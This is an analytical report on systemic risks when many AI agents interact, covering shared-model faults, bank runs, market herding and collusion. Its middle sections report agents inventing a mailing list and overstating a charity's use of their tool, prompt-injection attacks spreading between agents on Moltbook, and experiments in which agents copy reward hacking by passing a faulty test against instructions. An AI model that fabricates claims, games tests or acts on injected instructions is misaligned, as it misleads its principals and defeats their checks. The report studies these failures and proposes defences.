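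Someone also has to set the limits, because a lender that picks a less popular model bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to other lenders and to borrowers. Nagaraj and Lee show that organisations left to themselves spend too little on prevention for this reason. They also propose that operators keep a register of the model, prompts, tools and access keys that each agent uses. Without one, a limit on shared exposure would be hard to enforce.

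Using different models does not remove every common cause of failure, since agents can also go wrong together by conforming to one another.

### What diversity costs

Using several models usually means giving some of the work to a worse one. Suppose the second model in the two-model example is weaker and raises the ordinary losses of its half of the agents from 1 to 3. The expected loss rises from 2 to 3, and the expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of cases rises from 41 to 42. Over the worst 0.5%, the expected shortfall still falls, from 101 to 53. The operator accepts worse everyday results in exchange for protection against the rarest events, and whether that is sensible depends on how harmful those events would be.

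Diversity can also improve decisions when there is no fault or outage. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when competing firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. An algorithm ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. Each firm also has a human assessor, who judges independently of the other and ranks that applicant first 45% of the time, second 27.5% and third 27.5%.

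If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, and the outstanding applicant gets one of the jobs 75% of the time. If both use their own assessors, the second firm makes a separate assessment, and the figure rises to 77%. Each firm's chance of hiring that applicant is 37.5% when both use the algorithm and 38.7% when both use assessors. But if only one firm gives up the algorithm, its chance falls to 37.2%, so both keep it.

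The advantage of independent judgement disappears if the algorithm is much better. If it ranked the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, firms sharing it would hire that person in 90% of cases. Requiring firms to use different systems would then do more harm than good under normal conditions, and only the danger of a common shock could justify it.

Where one model is clearly the best, a reasonable compromise is to use it for normal work and keep another ready as a backup. This avoids most of the loss of quality that would come from using weaker models every day. The backup protects well against outages, but it helps with a hidden fault only after someone has discovered it.

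### Applying the manageability tests

| Test | Supplier outage | Faulty or compromised model | Same mistakes in separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone see it? | Yes, within minutes | Often only by comparing results across users | Rarely, because agreement looks like confirmation |
| Can someone act? | The supplier, and any customer with a fallback | The developer, for all users at once | No single party |
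| Does the control act in time? | Yes, if the fallback is ready and has enough capacity | Only if detection is fast or the release is staged | Unlikely without checks that do not rely on similar models |
| Can the damage be undone? | Mostly, but not where an urgent service was missing | Partly, depending on what users did with the answers | Partly, but mistakes may have built up for years |
| Has the control been shown to work? | Partly, in real outages | Mainly in theory and simulation | Experiments show the problem more clearly than a solution |

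Outages are the easiest of these failures to manage, but a known risk can still stop payments, as it did in the London failure. Whatever back-up Revolut had, some of its card payments and cash withdrawals failed. An organisation without a tested fallback can only wait for its supplier to restore service.

A faulty model is manageable when its developer releases updates in stages and someone compares results between users who have the new version and those who do not. That comparison is impossible if everyone receives the update on the same day.

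Detecting mistakes that separate models share requires evidence from outside the models. A lender can check its approvals against repayment records, but it has no such records for people it refused. To check refusals, staff could read a random sample of refused applications alongside the original bank statements. In the forty-lender case, seasonal workers would make up about 15% of refusals, so a sample of 20 would contain about three of their applications. A careful reader would have a good chance of spotting the error, even if every model on the market made it.

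## Errors, attacks and bad practices that pass from agent to agent

A failure can also start in one agent and spread to others through their messages, files and tools. For example, one lender's agent might write a false fraud flag into a credit file shared with other lenders. Malicious instructions can spread in the same ways, as can bad practices that agents copy from one another's work.

### Mistakes that later agents accept as facts

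An agent that takes over another agent's work often receives the conclusion without being told how uncertain it was. The first agent's guess reaches the second as a plain statement, and by the time a third agent reads it, two agents seem to agree. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a case, in which later agents in a chain estimating probabilities committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

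A well-documented example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a group chat and work toward a common goal. In May and June 2025, the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* reports that OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. All four agents, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a second Anthropic model, then spent four days trying to recover the contents.

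AI Digest's project timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, quotes an organiser's message to agents that thought they had lost a list of sign-ups. People repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed. The organiser wrote that one agent had probably invented the sign-ups, "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

Memory helps explain why such errors last. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents regularly condense their notes. After several rounds, only the conclusion remains, without its original uncertainty.

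An error can also grow as it passes between agents. In a later project, the agents offered charities an online tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which the agents recorded as proof that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

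It is less clear how often mistakes spread in this way. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of agents working in groups, across seven software frameworks. They identified 14 types of failure, grouped into poor system design, poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking of results. Between 41% and 86.7% of tasks failed, depending on the framework. These rates include failures that never spread, and they come from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so they are weak evidence of how often errors cascade today.

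### Instructions hidden in content

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. An attacker can exploit this by placing an instruction in a web page, message or document that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. If agents read each other's output, an agent that follows the instruction may also pass it on to the others.

Researchers have counted such attempts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Simula Research Laboratory's *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) found 506 among 22,614 posts and comments from a 72-hour period, or about one in 45. People had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave this way, according to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*.

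Other counts are higher. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* classified 10% of 137,014 items as injections. An earlier, smaller sample had given almost 19%, because one agent was posting large numbers of injections at the time. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that 18% of 228,684 posts were toxic, manipulative or malicious, a much broader category. The share depends heavily on the period and the definition, so no single figure describes the platform.

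These figures also count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. In one test, the security company Zenity published harmless posts with a link to its own website. The Decoder reports that more than 1,000 separate agent installations visited the site within a week. The test shows that many agents act on posts that appear to come from other agents, but it doesn't show that they pass the content on.

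Evidence is mixed on how readily agents pass attacks on to other agents. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester tried to make an agent broadcast a malicious message to other agents, and it refused more than 14 variations. But in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. The refusals are weak evidence of safety, because an agent with a 5% chance of giving in to each attempt would still refuse 14 in a row about half the time. A 5% chance can be enough for a large outbreak if each agent has more than 20 connections.

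### Practices copied from other agents

Agents can also copy a practice that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test.

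Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the automated check had accepted each submission. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The record might encourage cheating by showing a method that works or by making the method seem allowed. Vaid tested this by showing the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, so apparent permission matters. It is not the whole explanation, because in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

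The effect carried over to a second problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Replacing the agent with a fresh one that had only the first agent's notes removed most of the carry-over, and the figures were then 39% and 32%.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid warns against ranking developers on this basis, because another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and most experiments began with a cheat the experimenter had planted.

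### The threshold between small and large outbreaks

A failure's reach depends on its branching ratio, β, the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects directly:

β = connections per agent × chance of transmission along each connection

Nagaraj and Lee apply a standard result from the study of epidemics. If β is below 1, each round of transmission tends to be smaller than the last and the failure dies out. If β is above 1, the failure can reach a large share of all agents, S, which satisfies

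S = 1 − e^(−βS)

An agent escapes a failure only if no affected agent passes it on to that agent. In a large group with random connections, if a share S of agents is affected and each passes the failure on β times on average, then each agent in the group receives it βS times on average. The chance of never receiving it is e^(−βS), so the affected share is S = 1 − e^(−βS).

With 10 connections per agent and a 20% chance of transmission, β is 2. Substituting S = 0.8 into the formula gives 1 − e^(−1.6), which is also about 0.8, so an outbreak that takes off reaches roughly 80% of agents. About one time in five, the outbreak dies out early by chance.

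If the chance of transmission is only 8%, β is 0.8. The first agent affects 0.8 others on average, those affect 0.64, and so on:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents

The average stays at five regardless of group size. But the margin of safety is small, because an attacker could bring β to 1 by raising the chance of transmission from 8% to 10%.

The formula may overstate how far a practice spreads, because it assumes that every exposure has the same, independent chance of transmission. Vaid's results suggest otherwise. With gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, 17% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, 58% when it contained one and 68% when it contained three. If exposures had been independent, the last figure would have been about 89%. Apparently, some agents do not copy however many examples they see, or some problems make cheating harder.

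Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to do either. In networks where the honest agents gave no warning, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one.

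The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at most about 3% of the free agents could have copied it directly in that first round. Most of the early cheating must have begun elsewhere. Seeing honest teammates fail may have been one source, since 14% of agents in a separate experiment cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. The task also mattered, since no agent cheated on the networks' second problem.

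### Persuasion and conformity

Some failures spread by technical means, such as a stolen password or a tampered tool. Others spread by persuasion, when an affected agent makes a harmful request look legitimate and the recipient carries it out with its own permissions.

If each of the two routes has a branching ratio of 0.6, either one alone would produce outbreaks averaging 2.5 agents. Together they give a ratio of 1.2, and an outbreak can reach about 31% of agents. A security team that examined only passwords and tools would miss one of the routes and wrongly judge the group safe.

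Nagaraj and Lee add the two ratios because they assume an affected agent can pass the failure on by both routes, however it was affected. But a persuaded agent may be able only to persuade others, because it has no stolen password to share. In that case the larger ratio determines the threshold. That ratio is 0.6 here, so an outbreak that began with a technical compromise would average about six agents. Nagaraj and Lee think their assumption usually fits shared workspaces, where the harmful act is often writing something that other agents will read.

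Agents may also follow the majority without being asked. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average loss to its own, which multiplies the group's average loss by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1 in calm periods and 0.6 under stress, the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 2.5. Losses then more than double across the group at once, even if every agent runs on a different AI model.

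Nobody has tested whether λ rises under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 trading experiment by Hansen and Lee, in which language models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. The models were more likely to follow the crowd when instructed to maximise profit, so conformity depends partly on what operators tell their agents to do.

### Why different models did not stop the AI Village error

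The four agents that searched for the mailing list came from three developers. Using different models can protect against a fault in one model's judgement, but these agents all relied on the same faulty information, because they read the same chat and found the same empty file. A different model would have helped if it had asked where the list came from, but the other agents tended to accept o3's claims and write them into their own memories.

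In one incident, agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist, then treated people's corrections as an attempt to deceive them. The failed search did little to correct the error, since a missing file can look like one that nobody has found yet. Kozobarich observed that the agents began to treat their agreement with each other as evidence.

Nagaraj and Lee suggest a more general reason why mixing models may be a weak defence against persuasion. A technical attack often fails on software it wasn't designed for, but a plausible request depends on the task, which may be the same for every model.

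Mixing models can still help if some of them resist copying a failure. In the example with a branching ratio of 2, the ratio would fall to 1 if half the agents never copied it. But it is hard to know in advance which models will resist, as the conflicting results for Claude models show.

### Structured handoffs and checks against the original task

A structured handoff requires an agent to pass on its work in a fixed form, with separate fields for the claim, its source, any checks and any remaining doubt. In the mailing list case, the form would have listed o3 as the only source and shown that nobody had opened a file of contacts.

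An agent can also fill in a form with invented information. AI Digest's timeline, whose summary was written by a language model, reports that o3 supplied digital fingerprints for files that did not exist. Ordinary software should therefore fill in or verify as many fields as possible, for example by opening a file and counting its entries.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) identifies three places for checks: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the final result. The acceptance criteria matter because every step can look reasonable while the group drifts from its purpose. Someone can compare the result with the principal's original request and the original sources. In the Heifer case, rereading the charity's email would have exposed the false claim.

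The measured benefits of better organisation are modest. Cemri and colleagues found that one change to a system's workflow raised task success by 9.4%.

A faulty check can help a bad practice spread, because agents may treat its approval as permission. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see. None of the experiments tried this, but they did test warnings, which worked much better before a cheat was labelled as accepted than after. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning in the team chat and two after two warnings. When the cheat was labelled as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

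### Provenance labels and signed tools

A provenance label records where a piece of text came from, so that an agent can tell its principal's instructions from another agent's message. The label may have little effect if the agent can ignore it. In one of Vaid's experiments, a heading marked the shared record as for information only, but 80% of gpt-4.1 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 86% without the heading.

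Nagaraj and Lee propose a stronger measure, authority binding, which prevents an agent from using its principal's permissions to carry out another agent's request. For example, a lender's agent could read another lender's fraud mark, but the software would not let it refuse an application on that basis until someone had verified the mark. The agent might still be persuaded, but it could do less damage. Both measures require a reliable way to identify which agent sent a message, and deployments often lack one.

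Attacks can also reach agents through the add-on tools they install, which can run code. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found 14 fake tools uploaded to the public library ClawHub within days. A digital signature lets software confirm who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since, so an operator can allow only tools from approved publishers. A signed tool can still be unsafe, because the signature may be genuine even when an attacker has inserted malicious code into the publisher's official release, as happened at LiteLLM.

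### Segmentation and its limits

Segmentation divides agents into groups that cannot pass failures to one another. With a branching ratio of 2, an outbreak that starts in one of ten equal, isolated segments can still reach about 80% of that segment, but this is only 8% of all agents.

This limit applies separately to each starting point. An attacker who gets into three segments can reach about 24% of all agents, and one who gets into all ten can again reach 80%. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI makes such attacks more likely by lowering the cost of attacking many targets at once. Segments therefore need separate passwords, identity systems and software suppliers. If one stolen credential gives access to all ten, the division gives almost no protection. It also gives almost none against a common shock, which starts failures in every segment at once.

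A bad practice can also start in many places without an attacker. If 7% of agents cheat when working alone, as in Vaid's first experiment, a segment of 100 agents facing similar problems will almost certainly contain at least one cheater. Segmentation therefore works better against rare failures that start in one place.

Segmentation also has to cover every route. In the group where the technical and persuasive routes each have a ratio of 0.6, the operator might divide only the technical connections into segments. If each agent keeps the same number of connections, messages still carry the failure between segments, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the agents.

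Isolation blocks useful information as well as failures. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. An operator that segments its agents therefore needs a separate, well-protected channel for warnings.

### Applying the manageability tests

| Test | Mistaken output | Malicious instruction | Copied practice |
|---|---|---|---|
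| Can anyone see it? | Yes, by comparing claims with original sources | Crude attempts are visible, but successful ones may not be | Yes, if someone examines the work as well as the score |
| Can someone act? | Each operator, for its own agents | Operators, platforms and tool libraries, each for part of the route | Whoever controls the check and the shared record |
| Does the control act in time? | Best at the handoff, before others store the claim | Only if it blocks the instruction or limits permissions beforehand | Usually before approval, much less often after it |
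| Can the damage be undone? | Partly, if someone finds every copy | Not if an attacker has taken data | Often, by correcting the work and starting fresh agents |
| Has the control been shown to work? | Modest gains in experiments | Mostly theory and limited tests | Warnings work in programming experiments |

Ordinary error alerts will miss many of these failures. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tested groups of agents, found that faulty runs often finished without a clear error signal. Language models that later assessed the same results sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong, so adding an AI judge does not reliably identify the fault.

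Speed is a greater problem for malicious instructions. Zenity reports that agents connected to Moltbook through the OpenClaw assistant fetch new content every 30 minutes by default, without human review. If each affected agent passed an instruction to two others on average at the next update (a branching ratio of 2), the instruction could spread from one agent to about 2,000 in five hours. A reviewer who started work the next morning would be too late to prevent this, but a limit on what the agents could do would already be in force.

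Mistaken outputs usually leave more time to respond but can be harder to remove. If a lender deletes a false fraud mark from a shared credit file, any copies in other lenders' systems remain. Those lenders' agents may have summarised the mark in different words, so a search for the original text could miss some copies.

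## Agents that react to the same signals at the same time

Agents can also cause damage together even when none is faulty and none passes anything to another. They read the same public signal, such as a price or a news report, and take the same sensible action at the same time. Their combined action moves the price, and they then react to the new price.

Suppose a million households let AI agents choose between two electricity suppliers every day. Each supplier charges households £1 more a month for every 100,000 customers it has, because it must buy extra power at higher prices. Supplier A starts with 600,000 customers and supplier B with 400,000, so B is £2 cheaper. If all the agents respond at once, A's customers move to B. B now serves everyone and costs £10 more than A, so the next day all the households move to A. The switching never ends, even though each agent always picks the supplier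 that is cheaper when it chooses.

Now suppose that only 5% of the more expensive supplier's customers check prices each day. A has 570,000 customers after one day, 541,500 after two and about 514,000 after three. After that, the split stays within about 15,000 customers of even, and the bills differ by less than 30p. The agents follow the same rule in both cases, and only the timing differs. People who compare prices themselves tend to do so on different days, and this unplanned spread protects suppliers from sudden swings.

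### Deposits and trading

The same loop is more dangerous for a bank, which keeps only part of its deposits in cash. Large withdrawals may force it to sell bonds at a loss, and news of the loss prompts more withdrawals. Bank runs were already fast before AI agents. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a bond sale. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and had asked for another $100 billion by the time regulators closed it.

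Agents could shorten the process further by watching accounts constantly, but the danger depends on how much money they control as well as on their speed. Consider a bank with £10 billion in deposits and £2 billion in cash. If agents that respond to the same warning sign control 5% of the deposits, the bank can pay the £500 million they might withdraw, but if they control 25%, they could withdraw £2.5 billion, which is more than its cash.

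*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make a mass withdrawal by agents unlikely any time soon. Inertia is the weaker reason, because a customer who has delegated an account to an agent no longer has to make the effort of moving money. Deposit insurance probably offers better protection. An agent has little reason to move fully insured money for safety, although it may still move it for a higher interest rate. Insurance does not cover money above the limit, and most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above it.

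In trading, a fall in price can trigger sales that push the price down further. A recent example involved hedge funds that had borrowed heavily and followed similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites market intelligence that these funds' sales helped push up French borrowing costs. The effects on other markets were limited.

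### How following others multiplies a loss

Traders can follow one another through the price without exchanging a message. Suppose agents sell £50 million of a share for every 1% it falls, and every £100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. Bad news causes an initial fall of 1%. The agents sell £50 million, which lowers the price by another 0.5%, so they sell £25 million more, and so on:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2%

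The multiplier in Nagaraj and Lee's model of conformity has the same form. With λ again the fraction of its peers' average loss that each agent adds to its own, and u the average loss without this influence, the actual average loss L satisfies

L = u + λL, so L = u / (1 − λ)

Economists call 1/(1 − λ) the social multiplier. When λ is 0.5, as in the share example, the total loss is twice the initial loss. At 0.8 it is five times the initial loss, and at 1 or above the loop does not settle.

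The multiplier also applies to the risk from a shared model. In the earlier example of many agents exposed to one faulty model, the expected loss was 2 and the expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of cases was 41. With λ at 0.5, these become 4 and 82.

But a constant λ cannot create a systemic risk by itself. If many agents suffer only independent losses, which average 1, a λ of 0.5 raises the average to 2 every day, so no day is worse than the others. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that anyone who calls interaction between agents a systemic risk must explain what the interaction amplifies.

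### Following that increases under stress

Their stronger result concerns a λ that rises in bad conditions, so that the agents all follow one another more closely. In this version, they share only their environment. They have no model, tool or other component in common, and their own losses are independent.

Suppose their own losses average μ = 1, and λ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in 1% of cases:

- In normal conditions, the average loss is 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.
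- Under stress, it is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.
- The mean over all cases is 0.99 × 1.25 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.29.

With τ at 97.5%, the worst 2.5% of cases consist of the 1% with stress and another 1.5% without it:

Expected shortfall = (0.01 × 5 + 0.015 × 1.25) / 0.025 = 2.75

Adding more agents does not bring this figure down to the mean, and neither does giving every agent a different model.

The rise in λ is still a conjecture. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that agents defer more to others when they have little time or little evidence of their own. In markets, λ could also rise without any agent becoming more deferential. If half the buyers in the share example withdrew during a panic, £100 million of sales might lower the price by 1.6% instead of 1%. The agents would still sell £50 million for each 1% fall, but λ would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and an initial fall of 1% would grow to 5% instead of 2%.

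One remedy is to limit how far agents follow others under stress. Capping λ at 0.5 in the numerical example would cut the expected shortfall from 2.75 to 1.55. Another remedy is to divide the agents into groups that do not react to one another. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, which uses different numbers, this reduced the gap between expected shortfall and the mean from 0.121 with one group to 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011 with 64. They consider it a weak control because the benefit comes slowly and depends on the groups coming under stress at different times, whereas a general panic reaches every group at once.

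Supervisors would also find λ hard to measure. Agents may move together because they follow each other or because they all respond to something supervisors have not noticed, and total losses look the same either way. To tell the two apart, supervisors would have to run an experiment that changes which agents can see one another.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

The best-known example of such a loop between computer programs predates language models. On 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down about 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. In a joint investigation, two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found that an investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell 9% of the previous minute's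 trading volume, whatever the price.

High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Meanwhile, many other buyers withdrew. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

In the meantime, some shares had traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Economists still dispute how much the large sale contributed, and a London trader pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders. The large seller and the high-speed firms were using different programs for different purposes, so the loop did not depend on a common model.

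### Experiments with language-model traders

Nagaraj and Lee also report that the language models in Hansen and Lee's trading experiment ignored their private information to follow the crowd in 0–9% of decisions, compared with roughly 20% for the finance professionals. When told to maximise profit, the models still missed most opportunities to gain by following the crowd, and they followed it more often when doing so was unprofitable.

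These results are less reassuring about simultaneous reaction than about imitation. Participants in the experiment had private information, while agents in real markets often read the same news. A thousand agents that each interpret the same report independently can still all sell at once.

In a further test, Hansen and Lee marked good news in red and bad news in green but left everything else unchanged, including the stated probabilities. About a quarter of all decisions became plain errors, such as buying on bad news. If a data supplier made a similar change to its display, many agents might make the same mistake at once.

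To find out whether λ rises under stress, Nagaraj and Lee suggest repeating the study with less time, conflicting information or a higher penalty for being wrong alone. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are jointly studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets under Project Logos.

### What central banks have observed and what they expect

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The evidence includes *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Business Quarter reports that 80% of all surveyed firms used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% used agents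 that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The survey counted firms, so a small share could still include one that moves a great deal of money.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed similar dangers in a speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports him saying that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, and that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission.

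The sources describe a bank run or market crash driven by AI agents only as an expectation. Barr expects that traders who rely on a few models with overlapping training data could respond to news in similar ways. Agents might also detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank and move deposits automatically. The committee also expects that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if every agent works as intended.

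Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the Federal Reserve's survey contacts named AI as a major risk to the financial system. This figure is poor evidence that agents are likely to herd, because the contacts' worries included cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing and disappointing AI profits.

### What trading halts can do

A circuit breaker stops trading automatically once a price has moved by a set amount. For example, US share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% before the last part of the trading day. The pause interrupts the cycle of falling prices and further sales, but does not remove anyone's reason to sell. It gives people time to check whether the news justifies the fall, and gives buyers time to return.

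The evidence on trading halts is mixed. The recovery after the five-second stop in 2010 suggests that a very short halt can end a fall caused mainly by trading itself. In March 2020, when the pandemic gave investors strong reasons to sell, the 7% rule halted US trading on four days. On one of them, 16 March, the index still closed about 12% down, though nobody can know how much worse the fall would have been without the halt.

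A halt can also speed up the selling it is meant to stop, because investors who expect to be locked in have a reason to leave early. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. The market passed both limits within half an hour of opening on the rule's fourth day, and regulators then suspended it. US money market funds could similarly block withdrawals if their liquid assets fell below 30% of the total, and in March 2020 investors withdrew faster from funds that were approaching that level. Regulators abolished that trigger in 2023.

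AI agents could strengthen this effect. An agent that takes the rules into account may sell after a 4% fall to get out before trading halts at 5%, and if many do the same, the rush starts earlier. In a policy note based on work for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues suggest that authorities may need to apply circuit breakers more widely and more often as AI use grows. They don't test the proposal, and experience in China suggests that more frequent halts could worsen the rush to sell if investors can predict them.

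### Delays, rate limits and emergency loans

A transaction delay holds each order or payment for a fixed time, while a rate limit caps how much can move in a given period. The US exchange IEX, for example, holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second, which reduces the advantage of the fastest traders but would barely slow a fall in prices that lasts several minutes.

Limits that last longer could give a bank time to respond. In the earlier example, agents controlled £2.5 billion of deposits at a bank with £2 billion in cash. If each agent could move at most 20% of an account's original balance per day, agents could withdraw at most £500 million a day. The cash would last four days instead of perhaps a few minutes, and the bank could use that time to borrow or to sell bonds in an orderly way. The limit would need exceptions, such as for customers buying a house. Customers who feared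 a longer freeze might also withdraw their money themselves.

A limit on agents works only if the bank can tell an agent from a customer. The unauthorised attempts Barr described suggest that banks often have trouble telling who is acting. The Hong Kong Economic Journal article *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) reports that Barr called for technical controls on what agents can do and for banks to verify consent for each specific action. Business Quarter reports that some institutions already restrict outside agents' access to accounts.

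Emergency lending acts at a different point in the loop by letting banks borrow instead of selling bonds at a loss. Cecchetti and colleagues say central banks may need to lend faster and to more kinds of institution, perhaps using AI to manage loans at intervals too short for people to handle. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability* goes further, proposing loans that start automatically. Such loans could stop a run on a sound bank, but they could also postpone an insolvent bank's failure at public expense, so their conditions would have to be set carefully in advance.

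### Why no halt covers separate platforms

An exchange can halt trading in a contract because every order for it passes through the exchange's computers. Even with this control, halting one security can cause trouble in others. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times. When a share was paused, traders could not easily value the funds that held it, and some funds traded far below the value of their assets.

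Consumer agents act through many banks, shops and suppliers, with no shared exchange or central authority. Reid and colleagues note that failures in such open environments appear at the level of the whole agent population. Each bank sees its own withdrawals but may not know that nine others see the same. If one bank blocks transfers, agents may treat the block as a warning and withdraw from similar banks, so a halt at one bank could spread the run.

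A halt across platforms would need several things that an exchange already has:

- a measure of combined activity, updated within minutes
- an agreed threshold
- a way to distinguish agents' transactions from people's
- someone with the legal power to stop transactions on every platform

The developer of a popular agent comes closest because it could pause all copies of its own product. It could not pause rivals' agents, and a complete pause would also stop urgent payments. A narrower measure, such as spreading non-urgent transfers or price checks over several hours, would do less harm. In the electricity example, one developer could get most of the benefit on its own if most households used its agent.

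### Applying the manageability tests

| Test | Customers switching suppliers | Bank run | Market sell-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone see it? | Each supplier sees only its own customers | The bank sees withdrawals, but may not recognise agents | Yes on an exchange, though shared strategies may be hidden |
| Can someone act? | Suppliers and agent developers | Banks, central banks and deposit insurers | Exchanges and regulators |
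| Does the control act in time? | Yes, if agents check prices at different times | Only if limits or loans are ready beforehand | Often on exchanges with automatic halts |
| Can the damage be undone? | Mostly, unless a supplier fails | Insurers can repay deposits, but the bank may not survive | Exchanges can cancel some trades, but most losses remain |
| Has the control been shown to work? | Only in simple calculations | Deposit insurance and emergency loans have a record with people, not agents | Mixed evidence from past halts |

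Exchange trading is the most manageable of these cases because one operator can see the activity and stop it. Bank runs are more worrying because public authorities designed their tools, though strong, for depositors who need hours or days to act. Agents could come to control a larger share of deposits before anyone has tested those tools at higher speed.

Testing agents one at a time will not reveal the problem. Every household agent in the electricity example would pass such a test, since it always chooses the cheaper supplier. Regulators would have to give many firms' agents the same simulated shock, let their actions change the simulated prices, and measure how many respond the same way. They would also have to repeat the test as firms change their models and instructions.

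## Agents with different owners: price collusion and exhausted shared resources

An agent can do what its owner wants and still leave others worse off. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each use an agent that sets prices to maximise profit. If the agents match each other's price cuts within minutes, neither station gains customers by cutting, so prices stay high and both owners earn more at drivers' expense. Now suppose five fishing companies let agents decide how much to catch from one lake. Each agent fills its owner's boats, and after a few seasons the lake has no fish left for any of the companies.

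The petrol agents cooperate when society wants them to compete. The fishing agents don't cooperate, although all five companies would gain if they did. Both outcomes can occur without a fault, a shared model or messages between the agents. They also differ from agents reacting to news simultaneously, because each agent's best choice depends on how the others will respond later.

### The condition for stable high prices

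In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Each seller could earn more now by undercutting the others, but would lose profit later if they cut their prices in response.

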